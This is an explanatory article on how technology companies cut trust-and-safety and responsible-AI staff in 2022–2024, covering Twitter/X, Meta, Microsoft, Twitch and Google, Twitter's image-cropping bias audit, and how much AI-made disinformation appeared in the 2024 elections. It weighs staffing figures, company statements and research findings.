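# Cuts to trust-and-safety and responsible-AI teams at technology companies, 2022–2024

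## What trust-and-safety teams did, and how far the platforms cut them

Between 2022 and 2024, Twitter (renamed X in July 2023), Meta, Google, Amazon's livestreaming service Twitch and several other technology companies laid off many of the people who kept abuse and deception off their platforms. The industry uses the term "trust and safety" for this work and for the staff and systems that write and enforce a platform's rules. Some companies also broke up their responsible-AI teams, which looked for harms in the companies' own AI products. Critics warned that the cuts would leave the more than 50 major elections due in 2024 open to disinformation (false information spread to deceive), which AI had made cheaper to produce.

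Most of the jobs were fairly new. Platforms began hiring specialists in election safety, misinformation (false information, whatever the intent) and extremism after the 2016 US presidential election, according to Clare Duffy's 2023 CNN report, *'It's an especially bad time'*. By 2025 the field's professional association estimated that over 100,000 people worldwide worked in trust and safety, according to *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025), a study based on workshops with 33 practitioners.

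A company's total layoffs, its loss of safety staff and changes to its rules did not always coincide, though accounts of the period often conflate them. In June 2023, for example, YouTube stopped removing false claims that fraud had marred the 2020 presidential election, according to an AFP report carried by NDTV. Because this was a rule change, the videos would have stayed up even if YouTube had kept all its moderators.

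### How a platform handles a false post about voting

Suppose that a week before an election, someone posts the false claim that people can vote by text message. Anyone who acts on it loses their vote.

The platform may find the post with software. X's *DSA Transparency Report* (2024), which the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires it to publish, describes how X's software works. Some of it searches for keywords and common patterns of text, which lets X react quickly to new kinds of violation. The rest is machine-learning models that engineers train on thousands of examples labelled by human reviewers. Before a model goes live, reviewers check a sample of its results item by item. Afterwards, engineers and data scientists watch for sudden jumps in what it flags or in how often users complain, and adjust it. The software acts alone on some of the posts it flags and sends others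 to a moderator.

Users can also report posts. Between 21 October 2023 and 31 March 2024, X's moderators closed 9,936 reports from EU users alleging illegal content that threatened elections or civic debate. They found no violation in most of them (8,829), withheld 1,039 posts in the country concerned and deleted 68 worldwide.

The person who opens the report is usually a contractor. Platforms buy most of this labour from outsourcing firms such as Accenture, Cognizant and TaskUs, often in lower-wage countries. According to Blackwell, a typical contract moderator reviews hundreds of items a day, has seconds for each, and works from memory of complex policies that change often. Language matters a great deal because a reviewer has to tell a joke about voting by text from an attempt to mislead.

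Policy specialists write the rules that moderators apply. They decide which claims about voting break the rules, what counts as satire, and whether the penalty is removal, a label, reduced reach or account suspension. They also train the moderators. Public-policy staff deal with election officials, campaigns and governments. An election official who spots a text-message hoax before the software detects it needs someone at the platform who will respond.

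If the platform removes the post, its author can appeal and the company must review the decision. X received 343,652 appeals in those five months and reversed 47,843 decisions, or 14%. It reversed 17% of the appealed automated actions and 9% of the appealed decisions by moderators. Users appealed only 1.5% of automated actions, so these figures are not error rates for the whole system. Nearly all the automated actions were suspensions for spam and platform manipulation, which account owners probably seldom contest.

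The post may be one of thousands spread by inauthentic accounts, which hide who runs them or secretly coordinate. A moderator who reviews posts one at a time is unlikely to notice this. Investigators find these networks by looking for links between accounts. On a platform's election-integrity team, they work with specialists in false voting information. Such teams are small, so a company can lose one without much effect on its total headcount.

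### Twitter and X

Elon Musk completed his purchase of Twitter in late October 2022. On 4 November, four days before the US midterm elections, the company laid off about half of its 7,500 staff. Yoel Roth, its head of safety and integrity, wrote that evening that trust and safety had lost about 15% of its staff and that "core moderation capabilities remain in place".

Even if Roth's figure was right, the cuts could have seriously damaged election work. *Twitter layoffs gutted election information teams days before midterms*, a Washington Post story carried by the Anchorage Daily News, reported employees' accounts that the whole curation team appeared to have lost their jobs. That team added context to trending topics and debunked false claims about postal voting. People scheduled to watch for foreign disinformation that weekend also appeared to have been laid off. Remaining staff had restricted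 access to moderation tools, and a representative of one national party committee said Twitter's replies were delayed by hours. An audit commissioned by the whistleblower Peiter Zatko had found Twitter's integrity teams "persistently understaffed" even before the layoffs.

Detailed numbers took more than a year to appear, and they came from Australia, where the online-safety regulator, eSafety, can compel platforms to answer questions. In June 2023 it sent X Corp., the owner of X, a legal notice about online hate. X Corp. supplied the figures below, which appear in eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024). According to eSafety's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*, the regulator found several of the company's first answers incorrect, significantly incomplete or irrelevant, and formally notified X Corp. that it had failed to comply.

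| Staff worldwide | 27 October 2022 | 31 May 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trust-and-safety staff (employees and contractors) | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
| Engineers working on trust and safety | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| Moderators employed by the company | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Contract moderators | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |
| Public-policy staff | 68 | 15 | −78% |

These cuts can be accurately described as 12%, 30% or 80%, depending on which staff are counted. Contract moderators were by far the largest group, and their modest reduction lowers the overall percentage. If the worldwide total of 4,062 includes them, the rest of trust and safety fell from 1,342 to 493, a cut of 63%. The total probably does include them, since a company with 7,500 employees is unlikely to have had more than 4,000 other safety staff. However, X Corp. must have left moderators out of its Asia-Pacific count, because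 it reported 111 trust-and-safety staff there but more than 2,000 moderators.

In May 2023, the platform still had most of the reviewers who would have checked the false post about voting once it was reported. But it had lost four in five of the engineers who kept the detection software working, and nearly as large a share of the staff whom officials would have contacted. In Australia, it had no public-policy or trust-and-safety staff left.

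The size of the cut also depends on the starting date. X Corp.'s *Written Questions for Linda Yaccarino* (2024), its chief executive's answers to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, gives 3,317 safety staff and contractors for May 2022, 2,849 for May 2023 and about 2,300 for early 2024. That is a 14% fall from May 2022 to May 2023. Measured from the eve of the takeover, the fall was 30% by May 2023 and 43% by early 2024. For both sets of answers to be right, Twitter would have had to add 745 people between May and October 2022, and neither set explains that increase. Twitter may have hired them, or X Corp. may have counted differently for the two audiences.

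After the layoffs of November 2022, X cut its election staff again in 2023. In August it announced that it was expanding its safety and elections teams. About a month later it cut roughly half of its election-integrity team, according to Marketing Brew's *X lays off half of its election integrity staffers*, which cites reporting by The Information. The team had numbered around two dozen before Musk arrived. The September cut removed all four members in Dublin, including the team's leader, Aaron Rodericks, and left no more than six people, according to The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk Axes Half of X's Election Integrity Team*. Musk confirmed the news in a post that accused the team of "undermining election integrity" and added, "Yeah, they're gone" (reproduced in MediaPost's *X Cuts Election Integrity Staff, After Promising Expansion*). Kat Duffy (2023) noted in *Cyber Week Review* that it was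 unclear whether he had any evidence for this accusation.

X slowly began hiring again. In spring 2023 it planned an in-house team of moderators in the San Francisco Bay Area, starting with 75 people and growing to 500 if the results were good. It expected skilled employees who knew a language well to judge better than low-paid generalists. Musk preferred Austin, Texas, which was cheaper. By the time X announced the centre in January 2024, the target was 100, and Robison (2024), in *Inside the shifting plan at Elon Musk's X*, could find only about a dozen recruits, most of whom seemed to have come from Accenture. The Washington Times (2024) reported that X advertised more than two dozen further jobs in cybersecurity and content moderation in August and September 2024, but X did not publish how many it filled.

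X's moderator workforce continued to shrink, falling by almost 20% between its EU reports of October 2023 and spring 2024, according to the European Commission's *Commission requests information from X on decreasing content moderation resources* (2024). Over the same period, X cut the number of EU languages its moderators covered from 11 to 7. It dropped Bulgarian, Croatian, Latvian and Polish a few weeks before the countries where they are spoken voted in the European Parliament elections. X listed 1,849 moderators in one of its EU filings and said they did not work only on EU matters. Social Media Today calculated that this was one moderator for every 297,458 users, fewer per user than at rival platforms.

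### Meta, Google, Twitch and TikTok

No other large platform has published anything like the eSafety table. The platforms were also secretive about staffing before the layoffs. At a Senate hearing in September 2022, executives from Meta, TikTok, YouTube and Twitter all declined to say how many people worked full-time on trust and safety, according to TechCrunch's *Meta, TikTok, YouTube and Twitter dodge questions on social media*.

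Meta laid off staff in four rounds in 2022 and 2023. A Canadian member of parliament put the total at 21,000 jobs, "including in trust and safety", and asked why Meta had also dropped a tool that would have let news agencies and experts add comments to questionable articles (openparliament.ca). In June 2023 US senators wrote to technology companies about election disinformation, citing current and former members of Meta's safety teams who feared that the layoffs would weaken the company's response to viral election falsehoods and foreign influence campaigns (Office of Senator Klobuchar, 2023).

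It is unknown how many of the 21,000 worked on safety. In written answers to the Senate, Meta (2024) said that its safety and security workforce had grown from 10,000 to 20,000 by 2018, to 35,000 by 2020 and to "over 40,000" by 2022, and that it still had "around 40,000". Figures this rounded could miss a loss of a thousand people or more. The total also includes content reviewers, systems engineers and security experts, and Meta gave no breakdown by role. The total could therefore have stayed about the same while the mix of roles changed, as it did at Twitter, which lost specialists but kept most of its contractors. Meta's spending figures, which rose from about $5 billion in 2021 to about $6 billion in 2022 and fell back to about $5 billion in 2023, hint at some contraction.

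Even less is known about cuts at Google. YouTube's documented changes in 2023 were to its rules rather than its staff. Reporters described layoffs that year at Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds tools against disinformation and online abuse, but Google has not published staffing figures that would show their size.

Twitch laid off some of its trust-and-safety and responsible-AI staff in early 2023 and would not comment beyond its general announcement. A former employee told Clare Duffy that the company had recently expanded its outsourced capacity for handling reports, and thought this had made managers comfortable about cutting safety staff. The employee thought outsourcing was poorly suited to a live service, where nobody can check a video before it goes out. In the employee's view, outsourced reviewers could work through reports but would not plan ahead or rewrite a policy that had stopped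 working. CyberScoop's *Civil society groups press platforms to step up election integrity work* reports that Snap and Discord were also among the companies whose answers to Congress revealed substantial cuts to safety teams.

TikTok presented itself as an exception, telling the Senate that it had more than 40,000 trust-and-safety professionals and expected to spend over $2 billion on the work that year (TikTok, 2024). It gave no figures for earlier years, so its answer doesn't show whether the workforce was growing or shrinking. The number is also hard to reconcile with the estimate of just over 100,000 people in the whole profession, because TikTok and Meta alone would then employ about four-fifths of them. Companies evidently differ in whom they count. When the European Commission was later asked about changes to TikTok's moderation, Executive Vice-President Virkkunen (2025) replied that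 the DSA has no specific rules on the resources a platform must give to moderation. It does oblige platforms to enforce their own rules diligently, handle complaints effectively and be transparent about automated moderation.

### Why the companies cut

The first wave of cuts fits a general effort to save money. Technology companies had hired fast and then shed staff of every kind. Blackwell cites a count of more than 660,000 layoffs worldwide since April 2022. Twitter had an operating loss of $344 million in the second quarter of 2022. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said he wanted "a more optimal ratio of engineers to other roles", which put policy and operations staff at a disadvantage whatever they worked on. At Twitter, trust and safety as a whole lost a smaller share of its staff than the rest of the company. Its safety engineers were cut by 80%, but that was no worse than average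 if Social Media Today is right that about 80% of all staff went. This is not evidence that Musk singled out safety staff in the first months.

The September 2023 cut to X's election team is hard to explain as a way to save money. Dismissing a handful of people saves a company of that size almost nothing, and Musk himself gave a political reason for it. His wider aims for speech on the platform are clearest in decisions about rules and accounts, such as the reinstatement of thousands of banned users. Those aims cannot directly explain layoffs at Meta or Twitch. Katie Paul of the Tech Transparency Project, a research group, suggested to Clare Duffy that Twitter had contributed indirectly, because it "provided cover" for the others by moving first. That is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly the order of events, and companies under the same financial strain would have cut at around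 the same time anyway.

The American right also put pressure on platforms, accusing them of colluding with the government to censor conservatives. Republicans in Congress opened an inquiry into misinformation researchers, and in 2023 a court restricted the Biden administration's contacts with social media companies, until the Supreme Court put the order on hold that September. This pressure came rather late to explain the layoffs, since the big rounds at Twitter and Meta were over or under way by the spring of 2023. It better explains the rule changes of that summer. YouTube defended its new policy on 2020 election claims by saying that removals could have the unintended effect of "curtailing political speech".

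Katie Harbath, a former public-policy director at Facebook, gave Clare Duffy a less political explanation for the cuts. Companies had spent heavily on safety but their reputations had not recovered, and Harbath thought chief executives would at some point ask, "is this worth the investment?"

By May 2024, X was attributing its drop in moderators to automation. *X seeks DSA compliance with auto content check, company says* (Kroet, 2024) reports that Anna Zizola, who led X's EU policy work, told a Brussels conference that a long internal assessment had found automated tools more effective than human staff. Zizola said critics had misread the drop as a failure to comply with the law, and that X had hired more people for threat disruption and elections. A former insider told Robison that AI could judge posts with about 98% accuracy, while no company's human moderators exceeded about 65%, but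 did not say how either figure was measured. Automation may well explain the 2024 reduction in moderators, but not the earlier cuts, in which Twitter lost 80% of its safety engineers and only 12% of its contract moderators. A company preparing to replace moderators with software would more likely have cut a larger share of its moderators than of its engineers.

In defence of its cuts, X Corp. wrote to the Senate that press reports focused on cuts made over a year earlier, and that moving work in-house would reduce turnover and improve quality. It also cited its suspension of 12.4 million accounts for child sexual exploitation in 2023, up from 2.3 million in 2022. Meta wrote that its restructuring did not change its commitment to child safety, and Twitch told users in its layoff announcement that it took its responsibility to them "incredibly seriously".

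Of these, only X Corp. offered a measurable result, a rise in suspensions, which shows that a company can cut safety staff and still increase enforcement in an area it prioritises. But the rise could also reflect more abuse on the platform, and part of it came from software that compares uploads with databases of known abuse images, then suspends and reports the account without human involvement. Election falsehoods are harder to police automatically, because a falsehood like the text-message hoax can return in new words or another language, and someone has to recognise it first.

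## The break-up of responsible-AI teams at Microsoft, Twitter and Meta

Unlike moderators, responsible-AI staff examine their own employer's products, ideally before release. They might find that an image generator imitates living artists or that a photo tool crops out Black people more often than white people. They can recommend delaying or dropping a feature that colleagues want to ship, but executives usually decide. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, the fullest account of the Microsoft case, adds that a company may not want such risks in writing, because they can become public in a lawsuit.

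These teams were far smaller than trust-and-safety teams. Information Age's *AI ethics staff layoffs across big tech bring safety concerns*, which summarises a March 2023 Financial Times investigation, reports that the cuts affected only dozens of people across Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Twitter. A source told the Financial Times that Google's 12,000 layoffs included ethical-AI staff. Google called the claims inaccurate and said it was still investing in its teams.

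### Microsoft's ethics and society team

Microsoft's ethics and society team was largest in 2020, when it had about 30 members, including engineers, designers and philosophers. It helped product staff apply the AI rules and principles written by another group, the Office of Responsible AI. A former member told Platformer that people would read the principles and say, "I don't know how this applies", so the team showed them and wrote rules where none existed. The team also designed a role-playing game, Judgment Call, to help designers think through the harms a product might cause. By 2022 it was studying the risks of putting OpenAI's models into Microsoft's products.

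A reorganisation in October 2022 left the team with about seven people. Most of the others moved to jobs elsewhere in Microsoft. Platformer obtained a recording of the meeting at which John Montgomery, corporate vice president of AI, explained the change. He said the pressure from Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, was "very very high" to take OpenAI's latest models and "move them into customers hands at a very high speed". An employee asked Montgomery to reconsider, saying the company's negative effects on society were significant. "Can I reconsider? I don't think I will," Montgomery replied. He said the team was "evolving" and would not go away, and that more of its work would move into the product teams.

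The remaining members found they were too few to carry out their plans. On 6 March 2023, they learned on a video call with Montgomery that Microsoft was eliminating the team as part of 10,000 layoffs across the company.

The recording is unusually direct evidence that managers broke up most of the team in October 2022 because they wanted to ship faster. It does not explain why Microsoft dismissed the last seven members in March, when it was cutting jobs of every kind.

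Microsoft replied that its overall investment was growing. It told Platformer that over six years it had added people to its product teams and the Office of Responsible AI, and a spokesperson told Bove (2023), in *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams*, that "hundreds" of employees worked on AI ethics. Neither statement gave an earlier figure for comparison. Microsoft could also have increased its responsible-AI staff overall and still lost the people who did the former team's job. The surviving Office set policy and reviewed sensitive uses of AI. According to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*, Microsoft said in 2023 that it had declined to build some applications. Former team members thought the company now lacked a dedicated group to work with designers on what the principles meant for a given product.

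### The Bing Image Creator memo

One of the team's last projects concerned Bing Image Creator, which used OpenAI's DALL-E system to make pictures from written descriptions. In a 2022 memo, the team reported that a prompt containing only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting or photography, produced images "almost impossible to differentiate from the original works". Anyone could therefore imitate a working artist in seconds, which threatened the artist's income. The team also warned that complaints from artists would damage Microsoft's brand, and it objected to OpenAI's new terms of service, which gave users full ownership of images that might closely copy someone else's work.

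As a remedy, the memo proposed that Microsoft either block prompts that named living artists or build a marketplace that offered an artist's own work to anyone who searched for their name. Blocking names would have been simpler, but users could have got round it by describing a style.

Employees say that Microsoft adopted neither remedy before launching the tool in a handful of countries in October 2022. Microsoft says it modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns. Both accounts can be true if Microsoft made some other change. The company's reply, as Platformer reported it, did not specify what it had modified, so outsiders cannot judge whether the change dealt with the problem.

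Microsoft eliminated the team five months after the tool launched, so the cut cannot explain why the company did not adopt the team's remedies. The team had found the risk in time but could not make anyone act on it. Platformer saw a parallel between the memo and a lawsuit that Getty Images filed in February 2023 against Stability AI, which makes a rival image generator. But that suit concerned the use of more than 12 million photographs to train a model, not Microsoft's product.

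### Twitter's machine-learning ethics team

Twitter's team, led by Rumman Chowdhury, had more success in changing a product, but only after it had been in use for three years. From 2018 Twitter cropped photos with software that predicted which point in a picture people would look at first. In September 2020 a PhD student, Colin Madland, posted that the software had favoured his face over that of a Black colleague. Other users then posted their own tests.

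A few examples could not show whether the bias was systematic. In *Image Cropping on Twitter*, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021) tested the software on photos of celebrities, which they sorted into four groups by race and gender. For each pair of groups, they placed a random photo from one beside a random photo from the other and recorded which person the software chose, repeating this 10,000 times. Software that treated the groups equally would have chosen each one about half the time.

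Twitter's image-cropping algorithm chose women over men about 58% of the time and white people over Black people about 54% of the time, according to the figures in the company's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021). The racial gap was wider among women (57%) than among men (52%). Users had also complained that the software cropped photos to women's bodies, but the audit did not support this. For each gender, at most three in 100 photos were cropped to an area other than the head, usually to something like the number on a sports shirt.

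The cause was less clear. When the researchers scored each photo separately, the software's preference for white men over Black men reversed. They suspected that the software responded to contrast, since most of the photos had dark backgrounds, but called this explanation speculative. They also argued that equal percentages would not have been enough, because users would still have had no say in how the software presented them, and recommended removing this kind of cropping. Twitter agreed that cropping was "a decision best made by people" and by May 2021 was showing standard photos in full on its mobile apps.

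That summer the team ran a "bias bounty", a contest with prizes of $500 to $3,500 for outsiders who found further harms in the cropping software. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, showed that the software favoured young, slim and light-skinned faces. Other entrants found that it rarely selected people in wheelchairs and preferred English text to Arabic. The contest needed approval from the chief technology officer, Parag Agrawal, and staff mentioned his support to get past internal obstacles, according to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021).

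About a week after Musk's takeover, on the evening of 3 November 2022, Twitter began its mass layoffs by cutting the team, Gizmodo reported from former members' posts. Wired, cited by Bove, reported that members had known Musk meant to eliminate the team and had hurried to publish months of research before he took over. They had also been working on political bias, a subject on which Musk had strong views.

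### Meta's two teams

Meta broke up two groups with similar names. The first, Responsible Innovation, had about two dozen engineers and ethics specialists, who consulted academics, users and privacy experts about possible harms from new products. Meta disbanded it in September 2022, four years after its founding. According to *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* (Taylor, 2022), the company said most members would get other roles but did not guarantee jobs for all of them. In March 2023 Meta told Bove that most of the team's former members were still at the company and worked directly with product teams.

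The second group, Responsible AI, dated from 2019. Its tasks included checking whether Meta trained its models on sufficiently diverse data, according to Startup Daily. Meta split up the group in November 2023. Most members moved to the generative-AI team, which built products, and the rest to AI infrastructure, according to Verdict's *Meta disbands Responsible AI team to focus more on generative AI* (2023). Meta said they would continue to support responsible-AI work across the company. The staff kept their jobs, so it is misleading to count the break-up as a layoff. However, they lost their own unit, and most now worked in the team whose products they might need to criticise.

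### Central teams and embedded staff

The companies defended these changes as a better way to organise the work. When Meta decentralised its whole AI division in June 2022, it argued that central teams reach their limits when "the last mile proves to be too far" for the product teams that must use their work (Meta, 2022). On this view, an ethicist who sits with the engineers hears about a feature early enough to help change it, whereas a central team's advice may be ignored.

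Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, told Meyer (2023), in *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, that embedding ethical principles across Microsoft was "probably not long-term stable" without a central team. She had seen this approach on a visit to the company several years earlier. Embedded staff answer to managers who have to ship the product. Montgomery's remarks support this concern, because the product teams due to take over the work were under heavy pressure to release OpenAI's models quickly.

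The Bing memo supports Meta's complaint about central teams, because the central team in that case identified a risk but could not get its remedies adopted. But there is little reason to think embedded staff would have done better under the same deadlines. Central teams are also not reliably independent. Google fired the two leaders of its ethical-AI team after they had worked on research into the dangers of large language models, though Google disputes that this was the reason.

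Twitter's audit combined the two approaches, with two authors from the ethics team and one from a group that improved Twitter's own models. Executives were also willing to give up the feature, which probably mattered more than which teams the authors worked on. Meta's reassigned staff are the best test of embedding, but their results are almost impossible to judge from outside because objections raised within a product team rarely become public.

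Critics expected the break-ups to do harm. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, called the number of departures "shocking" and said companies needed such teams more than ever. But none of these accounts traces a product failure to a missing team. Meyer mentioned the hostile behaviour of Microsoft's new Bing chatbot alongside the layoffs, but did not say the layoffs had caused it. The chatbot was already public when Microsoft eliminated the team, so only the reduction of October 2022 could have contributed. To trace a failure to a cut, someone would have to show that the team would have spotted the fault and that managers would have acted on its advice, and the Bing memo gives reason to doubt that managers would have done so.

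### How the companies organise the work in 2025–2026

Microsoft now combines embedded staff with central review. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), "responsible AI champions" in the product groups help colleagues apply the company's standard, and the Office of Responsible AI advises on uses that could affect people's legal status, life opportunities, safety or human rights. Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft handled more than 450 of these sensitive cases and reviewed nearly 2,500 generative-AI products and features before release. Central review has thus survived on a large scale, but the figures don't show how often it stops or delays a product. Kevin Scott, whom Montgomery had named as a source of the pressure to ship, is one of the two leaders of the council that oversees the programme.

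In 2025 the Office also began giving early guidance on technologies that its formal policies do not yet cover. The ethics and society team did similar work when it wrote rules where none existed. Bing Image Creator now uses one of Microsoft's own image models. Its developers named violence, nudity and child safety as the key risks, but did not include the imitation of living artists, which was the subject of the 2022 memo.

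In May 2025, Meta divided its AI staff into smaller teams to speed up product development, without cutting jobs, according to Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025). In late June 2026, it hired the founders and other staff of Virtue AI, a safety start-up, but parted ways with them about three months later. A spokesperson told Gold (2026), in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*, that the arrangement "didn't work out as planned". Meta blamed a clash of working styles and said that its Superintelligence Labs still worked on safety, according to a South Korean report by 전 (2026), *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고*.

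Meta has since promised to set up a dedicated safety team again. In September 2026, it and five other companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Microsoft did not sign. Each signatory agreed to form an internal team to monitor model safety and to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

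## The warnings about AI disinformation, and what happened in the 2024 elections

Most of the public alarm about the cuts concerned elections. Critics feared that generative AI, which produces text, images, audio and video on request, would make deceptive media cheaper to produce and therefore more common. They also feared that platforms with fewer safety staff would catch less of it, so more voters would see it, which would distort their votes or weaken their trust in the result. Few critics made every part of this argument, and they disagreed about whether AI or the layoffs posed the greater danger.

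### Who argued what

In June 2023, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Peter Welch and Richard Durbin wrote to the heads of Meta, Twitter and Google's parent company, Alphabet, about the layoffs. They called the companies' weakened defences "particularly troubling given the emerging use of artificial intelligence to mislead voters". They asked how many people had worked on election falsehoods in each cycle since 2016 and how the companies were preparing for deceptive AI content. They also cited a report that Meta's election staff had fallen from 300 in 2020 to 60. The senators dated this report to June 2023, but the two articles in their footnote are from June 2022 and May 2023. If the figure came from the older article, Meta had shrunk its election staff before its mass layoffs began.

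In *Big Tech Backslide*, published in December 2023, the American advocacy group Free Press (2023) counted 17 policies against hate and disinformation that Meta, Twitter and YouTube had dropped. It warned that deepfakes (realistic images, audio or video made or altered with AI) would mislead voters about candidates. It also said the three companies had laid off more than 40,000 employees and contractors, many of them in trust and safety.

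The 40,000 figure counts layoffs of every kind. Meta's 21,000 job cuts, Alphabet's 12,000 and Twitter's roughly 6,000 add up to about 39,000. The report's author, Nora Benavidez, told Canadian MPs on the day of its release that the total was "nearly 41,000". A footnote to Benavidez's testimony (2023) mentions contractors who had worked on YouTube, and they may account for much of the difference. Most of the people laid off probably did not work on safety. Twitter, for example, lost only about 1,200 people from trust and safety.

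In August 2024 the Integrity Institute, an organisation of trust-and-safety professionals, argued in *Don't Let Generative AI Distract Us from the Real Election Risks* that AI was getting too much of the attention. The article compared a deepfake that nobody distributes to a misleading map carved into the wall of a remote cave. Social media companies distribute the content, and their recommendation software tends to favour divisive posts. Many of these companies had employed thousands of experts to protect the 2020 US election, but had since laid off many of them. The institute expected the worst results in smaller and poorer countries, because companies train their safety tools mainly on English.

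Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in 2023 that the alarm about AI disinformation was misplaced because AI makes false content easier to create but not easier to distribute. This is a good objection to the idea that easier production alone would flood an election with false content. It does not show that the layoffs were harmless, because a platform's safety staff can limit distribution.

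### The industry's accord

On 16 February 2024, at the Munich Security Conference, 20 technology companies responded by agreeing to take "reasonable precautions" against the use of AI to disrupt elections (O'Brien and Swenson, 2024, *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI*). The signatories included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X, and their number later rose to 27.

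The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) covers convincing AI-generated audio, video and images that fake the words or actions of candidates and election officials, or that give voters false information about when, where and how to vote. It does not cover written posts, so it would not apply if someone used a chatbot to write thousands of posts claiming that people could vote by text message.

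The companies promised that through 2024 they would work on watermarks and other signs of a file's origin, assess their models for election risks, and try to detect deceptive AI content on their platforms and respond to it "appropriately". They also promised to share techniques, publish their policies, consult outside experts and educate the public. The accord was voluntary and set no minimum for staffing. In it, the companies acknowledged that people could use older forms of manipulation for the same purposes. Just Security, a law and policy site that tracked the companies' pledges, noted that the companies did not specify whether software or people would enforce the new rules, and thought the layoffs made human review less likely.

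A year later, the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, compared the companies' own progress reports with their promises in *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). It found that 85% of signatories had given some information to Senator Mark Warner, who had asked for it, but fewer than half had responded to the Center or posted an update on the accord's website. X told Warner that its safety teams "remain alert to any attempt to manipulate the platform" and described no specific measures. The accord provided for neither audits nor common measures of success, so the Center had to rely on the companies' own accounts, and it is impossible to tell how much deceptive content the accord prevented. Just Security's *The Munich Security Conference Provides an Opportunity to Improve on the AI Elections Accord* recommended that companies follow the accord with consistent,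 well-resourced staffing of trust-and-safety teams.

### How much deceptive AI content there was

AI made deception cheaper, but deception was already cheap, as Kapoor and Narayanan showed in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They examined all 78 cases of AI use in 2024 elections that WIRED had recorded and found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. Some of these were parodies or chatbot errors. Candidates or their supporters used AI for campaigning in 22 of the 78 cases, and in 19 of those they seemed to use it only to improve their material. One Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis talked to voters using an AI clone of it, and told them he was doing so.

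For each of the other 39 cases, four of which were financial scams, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated the cost of making something similar without AI, using an actor, a video editor or a Photoshop expert. The estimate was never more than a few hundred dollars, which a campaign or a foreign government can easily afford. This comparison works well for single items such as a fake recording, but less well for an operation that wants thousands of variations in a dozen languages, because a few hundred dollars for each would add up.

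People who wanted to mislead voters mostly used cheap fakes, which are misleading media made without AI. Someone slowed down a speech by Kamala Harris, the Democratic presidential candidate, so that she seemed to slur her words. In India, someone cut the word "not" from a speech in which the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi said his rival would not win. A Russian network hired an actor to claim on video that Harris had injured her in a hit-and-run. The News Literacy Project, a US education group that collected misinformation about the 2024 election, found cheap fakes seven times as often as AI content.

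*Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) gathers counts from several countries. The table lists them with a figure for X from *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026).

| What was counted | Share involving AI |
|---|---|
| Misinformation rated by Meta's fact-checking partners during major elections | under 1% |
| 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages in India | about 1% |
| 1,695 fact-checks by the organisation Logically Facts | 1.35% |
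| Fact-checked content in Bangladesh (deepfakes only) | 1.9% |
| News Literacy Project's collection of US election misinformation | about 6% |
| Images in X posts about the US presidential election | about 12% |

The figure for X is the highest because it covers all AI images, including jokes and fan art. AI images were fairly common on at least one platform where Americans discussed the election, but fact-checkers rarely found AI in the falsehoods they examined.

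The best-known figure came from Meta. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, said that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of "all fact-checked misinformation", according to Axios' *Elections dodge deepfake threat*. Silicon Republic's *Meta claims AI content made up less than 1pc of election misinformation* (2024) reported this as a share of election misinformation. But as Clegg worded it, the total may include false posts about health or celebrities, in which case AI's share of the political ones was higher. The figure also counts only AI content that fact-checkers chose to examine and recognised as AI. It doesn't include how many posts there were or how many people saw them. Because the fact-checkers worked for outside organisations, it also doesn't show whether Meta's own smaller teams missed more than before.

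### Two deepfakes that moderators could hardly have stopped

In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received a phone call in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. *'Not the AI election'* (Tuquero, 2024), an analysis for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, reports that a political consultant had hired a New Orleans street magician to make the recording, which took 20 minutes and cost $1. Within days the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone calls, banned AI-generated voices in robocalls. By December 2024 the consultant faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges.

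The case supports the first part of the warning, since one person could imitate a president for a dollar. It has no bearing on the layoffs at social media companies, because the call went out by telephone and no moderator at Meta or Twitter could have removed it. The maker of the voice tool could have blocked clones of political leaders, a safeguard that a responsible-AI team might recommend. Once the fake recording existed, it was up to telephone companies and the FCC to act. Nobody knows how many people stayed at home because of the call. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that it could work only on someone who believed the president was personally phoning to ask them not to vote, and that a human impersonator could have recorded the same message.

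The other case did take place on a platform that had cut its safety staff. In 2024 Elon Musk shared a deepfake advertisement of Harris on X. X had signed the Munich accord, which covers convincing fakes of candidates but also calls for platforms to protect satire. X's staff did not need better software or more reviewers to find the post. However they judged it, a team of any size would have had to apply the rules to Musk, the owner, who a year earlier had dismissed half of the election-integrity team and publicly mocked it.

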